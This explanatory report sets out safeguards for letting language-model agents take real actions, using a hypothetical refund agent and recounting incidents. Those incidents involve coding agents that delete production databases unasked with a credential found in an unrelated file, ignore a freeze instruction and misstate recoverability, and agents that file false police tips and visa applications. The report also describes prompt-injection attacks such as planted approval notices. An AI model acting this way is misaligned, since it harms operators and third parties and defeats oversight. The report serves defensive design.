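# Preconditions for letting language model outputs trigger real-world actions

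## How a model's output becomes an action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A person who receives the output can ignore it, but software can also act on it directly by placing an order, paying out money, deleting a file or sending a request to another company's system. An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it choose and carry out such actions. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A *consequential action* is one in which an error would cause significant financial, legal, safety, security or personal harm.

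In an invented example, an online shop's refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day. The average refund is $60, and the shop caps each one at $200. The agent can read orders and the shop's policy documents, and it can call a payment API, which lets software send instructions to a payment company. If the agent granted every request, the shop would pay out about $120,000 a day.

### One refund, step by step

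A customer sends an instruction by writing that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asking for the money back. Before the model runs, the shop's code assembles the *context*, which is everything the model receives for one call: the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, retrieved documents, anything saved from earlier conversations, the results of earlier look-ups, and the list of tools. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, each tool has a name, a description and a schema that fixes which arguments it takes, all of which take up room in the context like any other text.

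The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a *tool call*, a structured output that names a function and its arguments for other software to execute. Here the first call would probably be a request to look up the order. The shop's code runs the look-up, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, and this loop continues until the model produces something other than a tool call. After a round or two the output might be:

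```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-5512", "amount_usd": 60.00,
               "reason": "arrived broken"}}
```

No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's code first has to parse the output. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists what the code extracts: the tool's name, the input, and an identifier that later ties the result to the request. OpenAI advises developers to expect several calls in a response. A separate OpenAI guide covers models that write programs that call functions, in which case a single output can set off a series of calls and a check that runs once per output would miss most of them.

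The next step should be a *policy check*, in which ordinary code outside the model accepts or rejects a proposed action before it is executed. In the shop's case, the code would compare the amount with $200 and check that the customer who is writing owns the order. Many agents lack this check. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that most current software for building agents forwards the model's call with little or no checking, and that monitoring products record the action only after the attempt. Their tool holds each call, then allows it, blocks it, or leaves it pending until a human has reviewed it. In their test, it blocked all 48 attacks, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. This is decent evidence that a check at this point adds little delay. But the test provides little evidence that the tool would catch a refund that is merely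 wrong, because they assembled the attacks themselves and the tool's detection patterns match things like database commands hidden in an argument.

An accepted call still needs credentials, so the shop's code attaches the secret key that the payment company issued to the shop and sends the request. Before sending it, the shop can discard the model's output without consequence. Afterwards, the payment company has an instruction with the shop's key attached, and no reason to treat it differently because a model produced it.

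The payment API either executes the refund and returns a confirmation, or returns an error. The connection may also time out, leaving the shop unsure whether the money moved. The code adds whatever came back to the model's context, and the model writes a reply to the customer. That reply is not reliable evidence of a refund, because a model can write that one is on its way when none exists. The payment company's ledger records the actual change.

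The *action path* is every component between the user's instruction and the change in the outside system, including the prompt, the model, the checks and the execution. Operators do not always control all of it. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and execution is usually complete before the application receives anything. A shop cannot insert its own policy check into that process, so it has to run the refund tool in its own code.

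### What differs from ordinary automation

Shops could automate refunds long before language models existed. A conventional script might issue a refund whenever a warehouse worker has marked an item as damaged and the price is under $200. A programmer can read that rule, and it always gives the same result for the same order.

An agent given the same task twice may not take the same actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each word, was 1, a common default. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving them the same arguments. Overall, 77.1% of the runs were correct.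 The success rate was 90.2% where the sequence of tools was stable and 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to failure.

It isn't safe to assume that last result holds for refunds. The arguments that varied harmlessly were things like search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages, whereas any change to an amount of money matters. The study is also a single-author preprint on models that are now old (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among them), so its rates are weak evidence about a current system. One finding looks relevant to a shop because customers often write vague requests. Agreement on arguments fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on vague ones.

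Even with the temperature set to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, the same input can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A provider's servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the servers are, affects the order of the additions. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks. If the output determines whether a customer gets a refund, that decision could in principle depend on how many other people are using the same provider at that moment.

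Engineers can remove this source of variation too, but the model may then repeat the same mistake every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that switching from ordinary sampling to temperature 0, with arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, made agents more reliable for some models but not others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 agent runs, reports that variance between repeated evaluations never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. In one configuration, the share of tasks solved dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats variation as desirable in a brainstorming tool but as a defect in an automated pipeline for building and releasing software, and a refund agent is much more like the pipeline.

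The other large difference is what the agent reads. A conventional script reads fields such as a price or a status code, while the refund agent reads whatever a customer who wants money types. *Prompt injection* is text in material the model reads that it wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a customer might end a complaint with a fake notice from the shop, stating that a manager has approved the full $200 and that no photograph is necessary. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains an open standard for connecting models to tools, acknowledges that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. The distinction is even harder for the refund agent to make, because the user and the attacker may be the same person typing into the same box. Injected text can also arrive through a delivery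 note saved with the order or a policy document that too many people can edit.

Security engineers call the result a "confused deputy". Someone with few privileges manipulates a program with more privileges into doing what that person could not do directly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the term. Here, the customer who cannot call the payment API can write to an agent that can. The log looks legitimate because the agent acted under its own valid identity.

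### Invalid, unauthorised and mistaken calls

A call can go wrong in ways that need quite different remedies, and "the model made an error" covers all of them.

| Kind of call | Example at the shop | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The amount is the word "sixty", or the order number is missing | The parser or the schema |
| Valid but unauthorised | A refund of $450, or a refund on another customer's order | The policy check, or the payment company's own permissions |
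| Authorised but mistaken | A $60 refund for a lamp that the shop has already replaced | Facts outside the call: shipping records, a photograph, a person |

Developers have largely solved the problem of invalid calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema, so that a field for the number of passengers contains the number 2 rather than the word "two". This guarantees only the type of each value, so the page's claim that there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls" doesn't cover whether the value is correct. A call can fit the schema and still list two passengers when three are travelling. OpenAI likewise warns that output from one kind of tool can be syntactically valid but semantically wrong.

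An unauthorised call is a valid request that the agent has no right to make. The system has to check who is making the call at the time it is made. The Model Context Protocol specification treats an identifier such as a basket number only as a name, and tells servers that authenticate their callers to verify authorisation on every call that uses it. By the same reasoning, knowing an order number doesn't entitle anyone to a refund on that order. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates an easily made design mistake with a hypothetical support system that relies on stored authorisation decisions from start-up. An attacker who has compromised one component can call account functions that should need a fresh check, and then moves on to the agents handling billing and refunds.

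Mistaken calls are the hardest to catch because they pass every check that looks only at the call. The shop can prevent some of them by limiting which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI's guide, which uses refunds as its example, recommends that if the application already has the order number, the developer should leave that argument out of the tool and have the code supply it. The model then cannot refund the wrong order, though it can still refund the right order for a bad reason.

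Systems can also treat an unauthorised call as a mistaken one. When a call fails, developers usually return the error to the model so that it can try again, and Anthropic notes that Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times. The Model Context Protocol classes breaches of business rules as correctable errors, along with dates in the wrong format. Retrying makes sense for a badly formatted date, but if a shop's model requests a $450 refund, telling it that the limit is $200 could well lead it to request $200 instead, or to make three smaller requests, each within the limit.

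### Whether an action can be undone

How much a mistaken call matters depends partly on what the operator can do afterwards. An action is *reversible* if the operator can restore the earlier state, as when someone takes a file back out of the trash. It is *irreversible* if no later action can restore that state, as when someone permanently deletes a file or sends a customer's address to a stranger. Some actions fall between the two. This report calls an action *compensable* if its effect stands but a second action can offset it. For example, a shop that issues a mistaken refund can charge the customer again or ask for the money back, though this takes staff time, loses some goodwill and does not always work.

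Software standards describe the effects of a tool only in part. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat with the same arguments. A tool without labels is treated as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat, which is the right default. A draft from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project added a label for reversibility, because a destructive tool might still be reversible, but the published post does not include that label. The labels are only hints, since a supplier can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The project recommends using deterministic controls for guarantees.

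Risk also depends on volume. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One wrong $60 refund is surely low-risk. But if the agent granted every request and 1% of its refunds were mistaken (again an invented figure), it would make 20 wrong refunds a day, leaving about $1,200 to recover from 20 customers. If a customer discovered a sentence that reliably produced a $200 refund and shared it, the 1% error rate would no longer predict the losses.

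### What a release decision has to answer

Before the agent gets a working payment key, somebody at the shop should be able to answer these questions about the whole action path:

- What may it do? A limit of $200 caps one payment. It does not cap how many payments one customer can receive, or the total for the day.
- What stops it? Some particular piece of code has to refuse the $450 call, and the refusal has to hold when the model has followed a planted instruction.
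- What does the shop record? The customer's message and the final reply are not enough to reconstruct which call went out and what came back.
- What did it rely on? The reason for a refund might come from the order record, from last year's version of the returns policy, or from a sentence the customer made up.
- How does it fail? If the payment API times out or the policy check is down, the money might go out once, twice or not at all.
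- Who can intervene? At 2,000 requests a day, spread evenly, about 83 arrive every hour, including the hours when nobody is at work.

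## What went wrong in deployments that lacked these safeguards

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted the database, both published accounts, so each can be checked against the other. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when the data still seemed to be lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* once the company had recovered the data.

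### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers use them. By Crane's account, it ran into a credential mismatch there, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage on Railway's servers that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

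The agent needed a token to delete a volume. A token is a string of characters that an API uses to verify that a request comes from an account holder. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also let anyone holding it delete production volumes.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API. The part that did the damage was short:

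```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The identifier doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. A policy check that read only this text could have blocked every deletion, but to block only the dangerous ones, it would have had to look up the volume.

Railway's API carried out the deletion request immediately. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. If a person had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their servers, Railway would have given the customer 48 hours to cancel.

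Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data.

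### Where the PocketOS accounts disagree

Both sides agree on the request and on how the agent got the token, but they disagree about who was to blame for how much access the token had. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete control and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS had used the broadest kind of token, and that other kinds were limited to a single workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

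One of those narrower tokens might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab's limits for them restrict where a token works, whereas Crane was asking for limits on what it can do. If the domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production, and a production token could presumably still delete the production volume. To prevent the deletion, a scoped credential (one that carries only the permissions a task needs) would have had to allow domain changes but not deletions.

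The backups had survived. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS therefore spent a weekend working from three-month-old data even though newer copies existed. Keeping backups out of reach of the credential that can delete the original shortens an outage only if someone knows the backups exist and can restore them quickly.

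Published accounts also conflict on how much data PocketOS lost. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, but Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Full or nearly full recovery is most likely, because the founder confirmed it himself after two days of publicly attacking Railway. Techzine's version matches his first post, and the OECD's 30 hours may be the time that had passed when he wrote that post.

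Later retellings are even less accurate. In September, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) described the agent finding a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, when the key was actually a Railway token.

The record is weakest on why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier output, and nobody has published anything better. The agent's reply also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. That wording does not cover a storage volume, so the rule may never have prohibited this call. Either way, Crane is right more generally that instructions in a prompt are advisory and that other software has to enforce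 them.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but doesn't mention whether PocketOS required a person to approve each command. So it is unclear whether Cursor's feature failed or PocketOS had removed the check by letting the agent approve its own commands.

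### Two other database deletions

In July 2025, a Replit agent that builds software from written requests deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product and posting about it on X. Lemkin wrote that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. That instruction existed only as text in the conversation. The agent also told him that he could not restore the earlier version, but he did.

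Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases, where an agent builds and tests, from production ones. The basic facts are therefore fairly certain, since Replit had good reason to dispute them if it could.

A year later, a newer model did something similar in a less obvious way. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about the incident. The title, which means "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame", comes from the agent's message. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

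The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing database repairs. One Prisma command, `prisma migrate diff`, compares two versions of a database's structure and can use a shadow database, a disposable copy in which it replays past changes. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is meant to be disposable. The tool then began to rebuild the structure from an outdated folder of past changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the folder had no record of them.

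This is harder to guard against than the PocketOS request because a command that compares two things sounds harmless. A filter that searched for words like "delete" or "drop" would have let it through, and a person approving commands one by one could easily have approved it. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and confirmation before risky commands. A login that could only read the live database would have stopped the wipe whatever the command looked like, though the developer would have needed a test copy for the repair work.

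The headline's claim that the agent "confused" production with a test environment is an inference from the wrong address in that field. All the evidence for the case comes from the developer. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page marks the deletion as reported, and notes that the developer had granted access to production and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The database lists three reports of the incident, but they may not be independent. Antipov's article, for example, relies on the Reddit post. The harm was modest because this was a personal project.

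### A deletion that may not involve an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November until 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated this as an unconfirmed report and raised the questions of what the agent's task had been and what had happened to the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* included "reportedly" in its headline, but its opening sentence stated as fact that an agent had deleted the edit.

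The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's position changed during the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an agent. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By about three in the afternoon, TV4 was attributing the loss to human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff declined to comment. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim about an agent as disputed, and five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, led with the denial.

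The programme director's wording would fit a person who ran an agent carelessly, but TV4 ruled out AI altogether in its final statement. The case shouldn't count as evidence about agents, because the sources on one side are anonymous and the broadcaster on the other is protecting its programme. A server log of which account sent the deletion could probably have settled the question the same day. The failed backup matters whoever was responsible, since the season could be edited again only because the raw footage survived.

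### Messages sent to the wrong people

Operators eventually recovered most or all of the data in the three database cases, but a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken in other organisations' systems. *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (Observator News, citing Euronews) describes one from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted made-up information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while working through test tasks. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 false and incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

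To do this, the agents must have been able to submit forms on live public websites. A test that involves reading the web doesn't normally need that permission, and blocking submissions to sites outside an approved list would have taken little effort. Anthropic's disclosure of a failure by its own model is stronger evidence than an anonymous source, although a company chooses what to disclose and how to describe it. An operator can tell the police that a tip was false but cannot give back the time an investigator has already spent on it, so the action is at best compensable, in the terms used for refunds.

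### The cases side by side

The missing checks and cheapest measures listed in the table are judgements based on the published sequence of events, since nobody has released costs or a full technical investigation.

| Case | First unsafe permission | Missing check | Evidence afterwards | Cheapest measure that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent could read a token with power over the whole account | Nothing delayed or questioned a deletion sent through the API | Accounts from the founder and from Railway, and the text of the request | For Railway, extending its existing 48-hour delay to the API; for PocketOS, keeping the token where the agent could not read it |
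| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could change the live database while building | The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation | The user's posts and the chief executive's acknowledgement | A separate development database |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The agent had full access to the live database | Prisma wiped the database it was given without asking | The developer's Reddit post | A test copy for repairs and a read-only login for the live database |
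| Television edit, October 2026 | Unknown; reportedly an agent's access to the server | A working backup | Unnamed sources against TV4's denial | A trial restore of the backup |
| False police tip, July 2026 | The agent could submit forms on live websites | Nothing reviewed submissions before they went out | Anthropic's own report, as retold in the press | A short list of sites that accept submissions from the agent |

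Railway and Replit both adopted the measure in the last column after their incidents. Abdelwahab reports that all deletions through Railway's API now wait 48 hours, and that Railway also delays deleting backups. The speed of the change suggests that the delay took little work to add. Railway had already built it for deletions made in the dashboard, but had left it out of the API, which scripts and agents use.

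### From incidents to requirements

It is tempting to read the column of missing checks as a list of requirements. There are several reasons to be careful.

Many of these accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote, and he blamed two suppliers for the loss he described. Abdelwahab was defending one of those suppliers and promoting its products. He claims that an agent using Railway's official connection for agents cannot "go rogue" because the connection offers a fixed set of tools, but a refund agent with only one tool could still use it to pay the wrong customer. Regulators investigated the trading firm Knight Capital after its software failed in 2012 and published their findings, but no comparable outside inquiry has established the facts of any case in the table.

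Nobody has counted the deployments in which nothing went wrong. A safeguard that most operators lack will be missing from most incidents even if it is useless. Suppose, for illustration, that nine deployments in ten have no approval step and that they are otherwise alike. If approval steps had no effect, 90% of deletions would happen in deployments without one. If they prevented 80% of deletions, the share would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. The chance that three deletions in a row would all lack an approval step is then about 73% if the step has no effect and 94% if it prevents 80% of deletions. Three such cases are therefore very weak evidence that approval steps work.

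The PocketOS and Replit incidents both show that an agent can break a written instruction. We can't calculate from these stories how often that happens, because cases in which an agent obeys its instructions don't make the news.

Hindsight also makes any missing safeguard look obvious and its drawbacks easy to forget. Railway's API, for example, deleted things immediately because automated deployment scripts relied on it doing so. A different token, a person approving the command, a separate backup, or an agent that stopped when its login failed could also have saved PocketOS. We can't conclude from this incident that an operator needs all of these safeguards.

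A single incident can show that a path to harm exists. It also lets us work out what a proposed safeguard would have done with the request that was actually sent, which is a more useful test than counting incidents. With the 48-hour delay, the founder of PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion, because he raised the alarm within ten minutes. A credential without permission to delete volumes would also have stopped this request, because Railway would have refused it whatever the model produced.

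Other safeguards are weaker. Requiring the caller to type the volume's name before deleting it would slow down a person, but an agent can type a name, so Crane asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. Human approval depends on the reviewer recognising the danger. A reviewer would probably have stopped a command containing `volumeDelete`, but might well have approved `prisma migrate diff`.

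The test is less reassuring for the refund agent. If the shop held every refund for a day before sending it to the payment company, it could cancel the mistaken ones, but only if somebody noticed them in that time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately because its whole product had stopped working. A single wrong $60 refund doesn't stop anything, so the shop might not find it until it checked its accounts at the end of the month.

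## Deciding what the model may do and enforcing it outside the model

A shop that might not notice a wrong refund until the end of the month has to limit what the agent can pay out before it pays anything. The shop should first ask whether a model needs to choose the action at all.

### When fixed code would do

Some refunds need no judgement. If the carrier has recorded a parcel as lost, the shop's database already holds everything needed to decide, and a few lines of code can issue the refund. A refund button on the order page would handle many other requests, because the customer would pick the order and the reason from lists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend considering alternatives like these, including dropping a low-value process altogether. The shop might find, for example, that refunding every complaint under $10 is cheaper than assessing each one.

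A model is useful when the facts arrive as free text. A customer might write that the lamp works but the shade is cracked and it was a present, which doesn't fit neatly into any list of reasons. The model could sort the message into a category such as damaged, late or wrong item, and ordinary code could use the category and the order record to calculate whether a payment is due and how much. A customer who fooled the model would get the wrong category, but the code would still apply that category's rules. Letting the model choose its own actions makes sense only for the remaining requests, where the next step depends on what the last look-up found.

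### The action register

An action register lists everything the agent could do with its tools and credentials, and marks each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. A conditional action goes ahead only if certain checks pass. Anything missing from the list is prohibited. The list has to cover everything the credentials allow, whatever their intended purpose. PocketOS, for example, created its token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete databases.

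The marking depends on how much harm one error does, whether the operator can reverse it, how many people or dollars repeated errors could reach (scale), and how quickly that could happen compared with how quickly anyone could stop it (speed). For the refund agent, part of the register might look like this:

| Action | Harm from one error | Can the shop undo it? | Scale and speed | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
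| Look up the customer's own order | Very small | Nothing to undo | One customer at a time | Permitted |
| Look up other customers' orders | Reveals someone's address and purchases | No | Thousands of customers within minutes | Prohibited |
| Refund up to $200 to the original card | Up to $200 | Partly, by asking for the money back | Thousands of dollars an hour | Conditional on automatic checks |
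| Refund more than $200 to the original card | The price of the order | Partly | Tens of thousands of dollars an hour | Conditional on staff approval |
| Refund to a different card | The price of the order | Rarely | As fast as thieves can write in | Prohibited |
| Change the agent's own limits | Removes the other protections | Only for future actions | Immediate | Prohibited |

Published advice is stricter about payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, puts payments and external messages in a high-consequence tier where the owner has to approve each action again. If the shop followed this literally, staff would have to approve every refund and reply, and the agent would save them little work. The shop can reasonably argue that a small refund to the original card is mostly recoverable, but that argument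 depends on the limits being enforced.

Broad entries in the register hide dangerous actions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An entry for "write files" would permit both actions, whereas separate entries for installing a patch and deleting logs could be marked differently.

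Some actions are harmless separately but not together. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but reading the file and then sending an email can leak it. The register therefore needs to list prohibited sequences too. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that authorises agents' calls one at a time, checks each request against the combinations the policy forbids within a session.

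### Why an instruction in the prompt isn't enough

Adding "never refund more than $200" to the shop agent's standing instructions is worthwhile because it should reduce the number of bad calls and help the model explain the rule to customers. But an instruction planted in a customer's message can override it. Code that compares the refund amount with $200 can't be overridden this way, because the message isn't part of its input.

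Even a model that usually obeys isn't safe against someone who keeps trying, which is why Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent is unacceptable for irreversible actions. If a model refused 99% of manipulative requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Models can do far worse than that. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test in which the context contained a spoofed record. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call 99.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 did so every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Software outside the model rejected every call that lacked a valid token. It was designed to do so, so this last result doesn't measure the models' behaviour, as the paper notes. The gap between models matters to the shop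 because if its $200 limit existed only in the prompt, changing the model could make the limit ineffective.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared a written instruction with enforced rules. They asked an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document that contained a planted instruction to send top-secret files to an outside address. The agent sent the files in all five trials when only a prompt told it not to leak data, and in none when their tool FORGE checked each action. Five trials of a small, old model are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail, but they do show that enforced rules can stop a leak that a written instruction fails to prevent in the same agent.

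*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a larger test. Uchibeke's company develops the Open Agent Passport, a policy-checking tool, and runs a public contest in which people try to talk a banking agent into transferring money. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, and the model declined to produce a transfer in 202 attempts. On the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed.

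That comparison is less impressive than it looks because, according to the paper, the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so genuine transfers would have failed too. It confirms that persuading a model doesn't change what the code behind it allows, but the shop can't use it to judge how well a policy would hold up if the policy had to let honest customers through.

### The checks in order

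Enforcement starts with the tools the model can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats that set of tools as the agent's standing authority, and recommends exposing risky ones only when the task needs them. Many systems do the opposite. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task requires them. The refund agent doesn't need a general tool for sending requests to the payment company, or even one with an amount in it. A narrower call would be:

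```
{"name": "request_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-5512", "reason": "arrived_broken"}}
```

The model can no longer ask for $450 or name another card, because the tool has nowhere to put either.

The code then applies schema validation, rejecting missing fields, unknown fields and reasons that aren't on the list. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that does this with fixed rules, then uses one or more language models to judge whether the function and its values make sense. These models might catch mistakes that the rules miss, but they also read the message history, so a planted instruction that misled the agent could mislead them too. They are therefore better used for refusing calls that pass the rules than for granting permission.

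The code then has to authorise the individual call. It takes the customer's identity from the login session and checks whether this person may have a refund on this order now. Security engineers use the term *complete mediation* for checking every attempt at the moment of use. In *AgentCap*, a policy engine issues a token for the proposed call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call on. The agent also has to declare a purpose. Since the model writes that declaration, *AgentCap* doesn't treat it as evidence of good intentions. It uses the declaration only to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

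*Least privilege* means giving each component only the access its task requires. The shop can apply it most firmly through credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions just before they are needed, and replacing permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job is complete. A token that allows one refund on one order for five minutes is of little use to a thief. Payment companies may not offer tokens this narrow, but the shop can issue them from a small service of its own that holds the real payment key. The agent's environment should never contain that key.

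Code that uses an *allowlist* accepts only the values on the list. For refunds, the list of destinations can contain only the card used to pay for the order. Someone needs to be responsible for keeping longer lists up to date, because outdated ones can give an agent access that nobody intended.

Immediately before paying, the code checks the current state of the order, which may have changed since the model read it. For example, a colleague could have sent a replacement lamp while the agent was composing its request. Finally, the code checks the payment against limits on the amount, the hourly rate and the total.

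Attaching such conditions to the payment function itself helps, because they then apply however the agent reaches it. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a short program to pay "half of the bill", taking the amount from a message. The program doesn't check that the amount is under the limit or ask the user to confirm. A condition on the payment function stops the program when it runs, and automated analysis can find both omissions beforehand.

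Where the checks run also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six locations and find that checks closer to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks closer to the outside service. In their example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden request to email someone's salary to an outside address. The email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or send this message. Similarly, a payment company can't tell a wrongful $60 refund from a legitimate one. The shop should run its own check against the order details and also ask the payment company to cap refunds, in case another program gets the key.

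### How a valid call can pay the wrong person

Checking only the name and format of a tool call leaves its most important values unchecked. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a `send_money` tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the policy only lists permitted tools, and `send_money` is one of them, the model can enter any recipient. *ToolFence* instead assigns each sensitive argument a source before the agent runs, such as a specific field in the result of a particular look-up. *ActGov* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a value can be harmless when it comes from the user and malicious when it comes from an untrusted email.

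These systems mostly protect an honest user from deceptive content in documents. For example, *AgentCap* can allow a payment that the user requested while rejecting a recipient that came from a file. The shop can't rely on that distinction, because it can't assume the customer's own request is honest. It can trust its order database, the *system of record* for who bought what. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) has a rule that does apply to the shop. Registering a tool fixes its destination, and nothing the model writes can change the decision, including a claim of authority inside a tool argument.

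For the refund agent, the policy check might be:

```
order = orders.find(call.order_id)
if order.customer != session.customer:   refuse
if order.refunded or order.replaced:     refuse
amount = order.price_paid
if amount > 200:                         send to staff
if not budget.reserve(amount):           send to staff
payments.refund(order.original_card, amount)
```

The model supplies only the order number and the reason. The customer's identity comes from the login, and everything about the order comes from the database. If the model supplies another customer's order number, the second line rejects it. For partial refunds, the model could propose an amount, with the price paid as the limit. The code also has to lock the order while processing it, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find the order unrefunded and both issue a refund.

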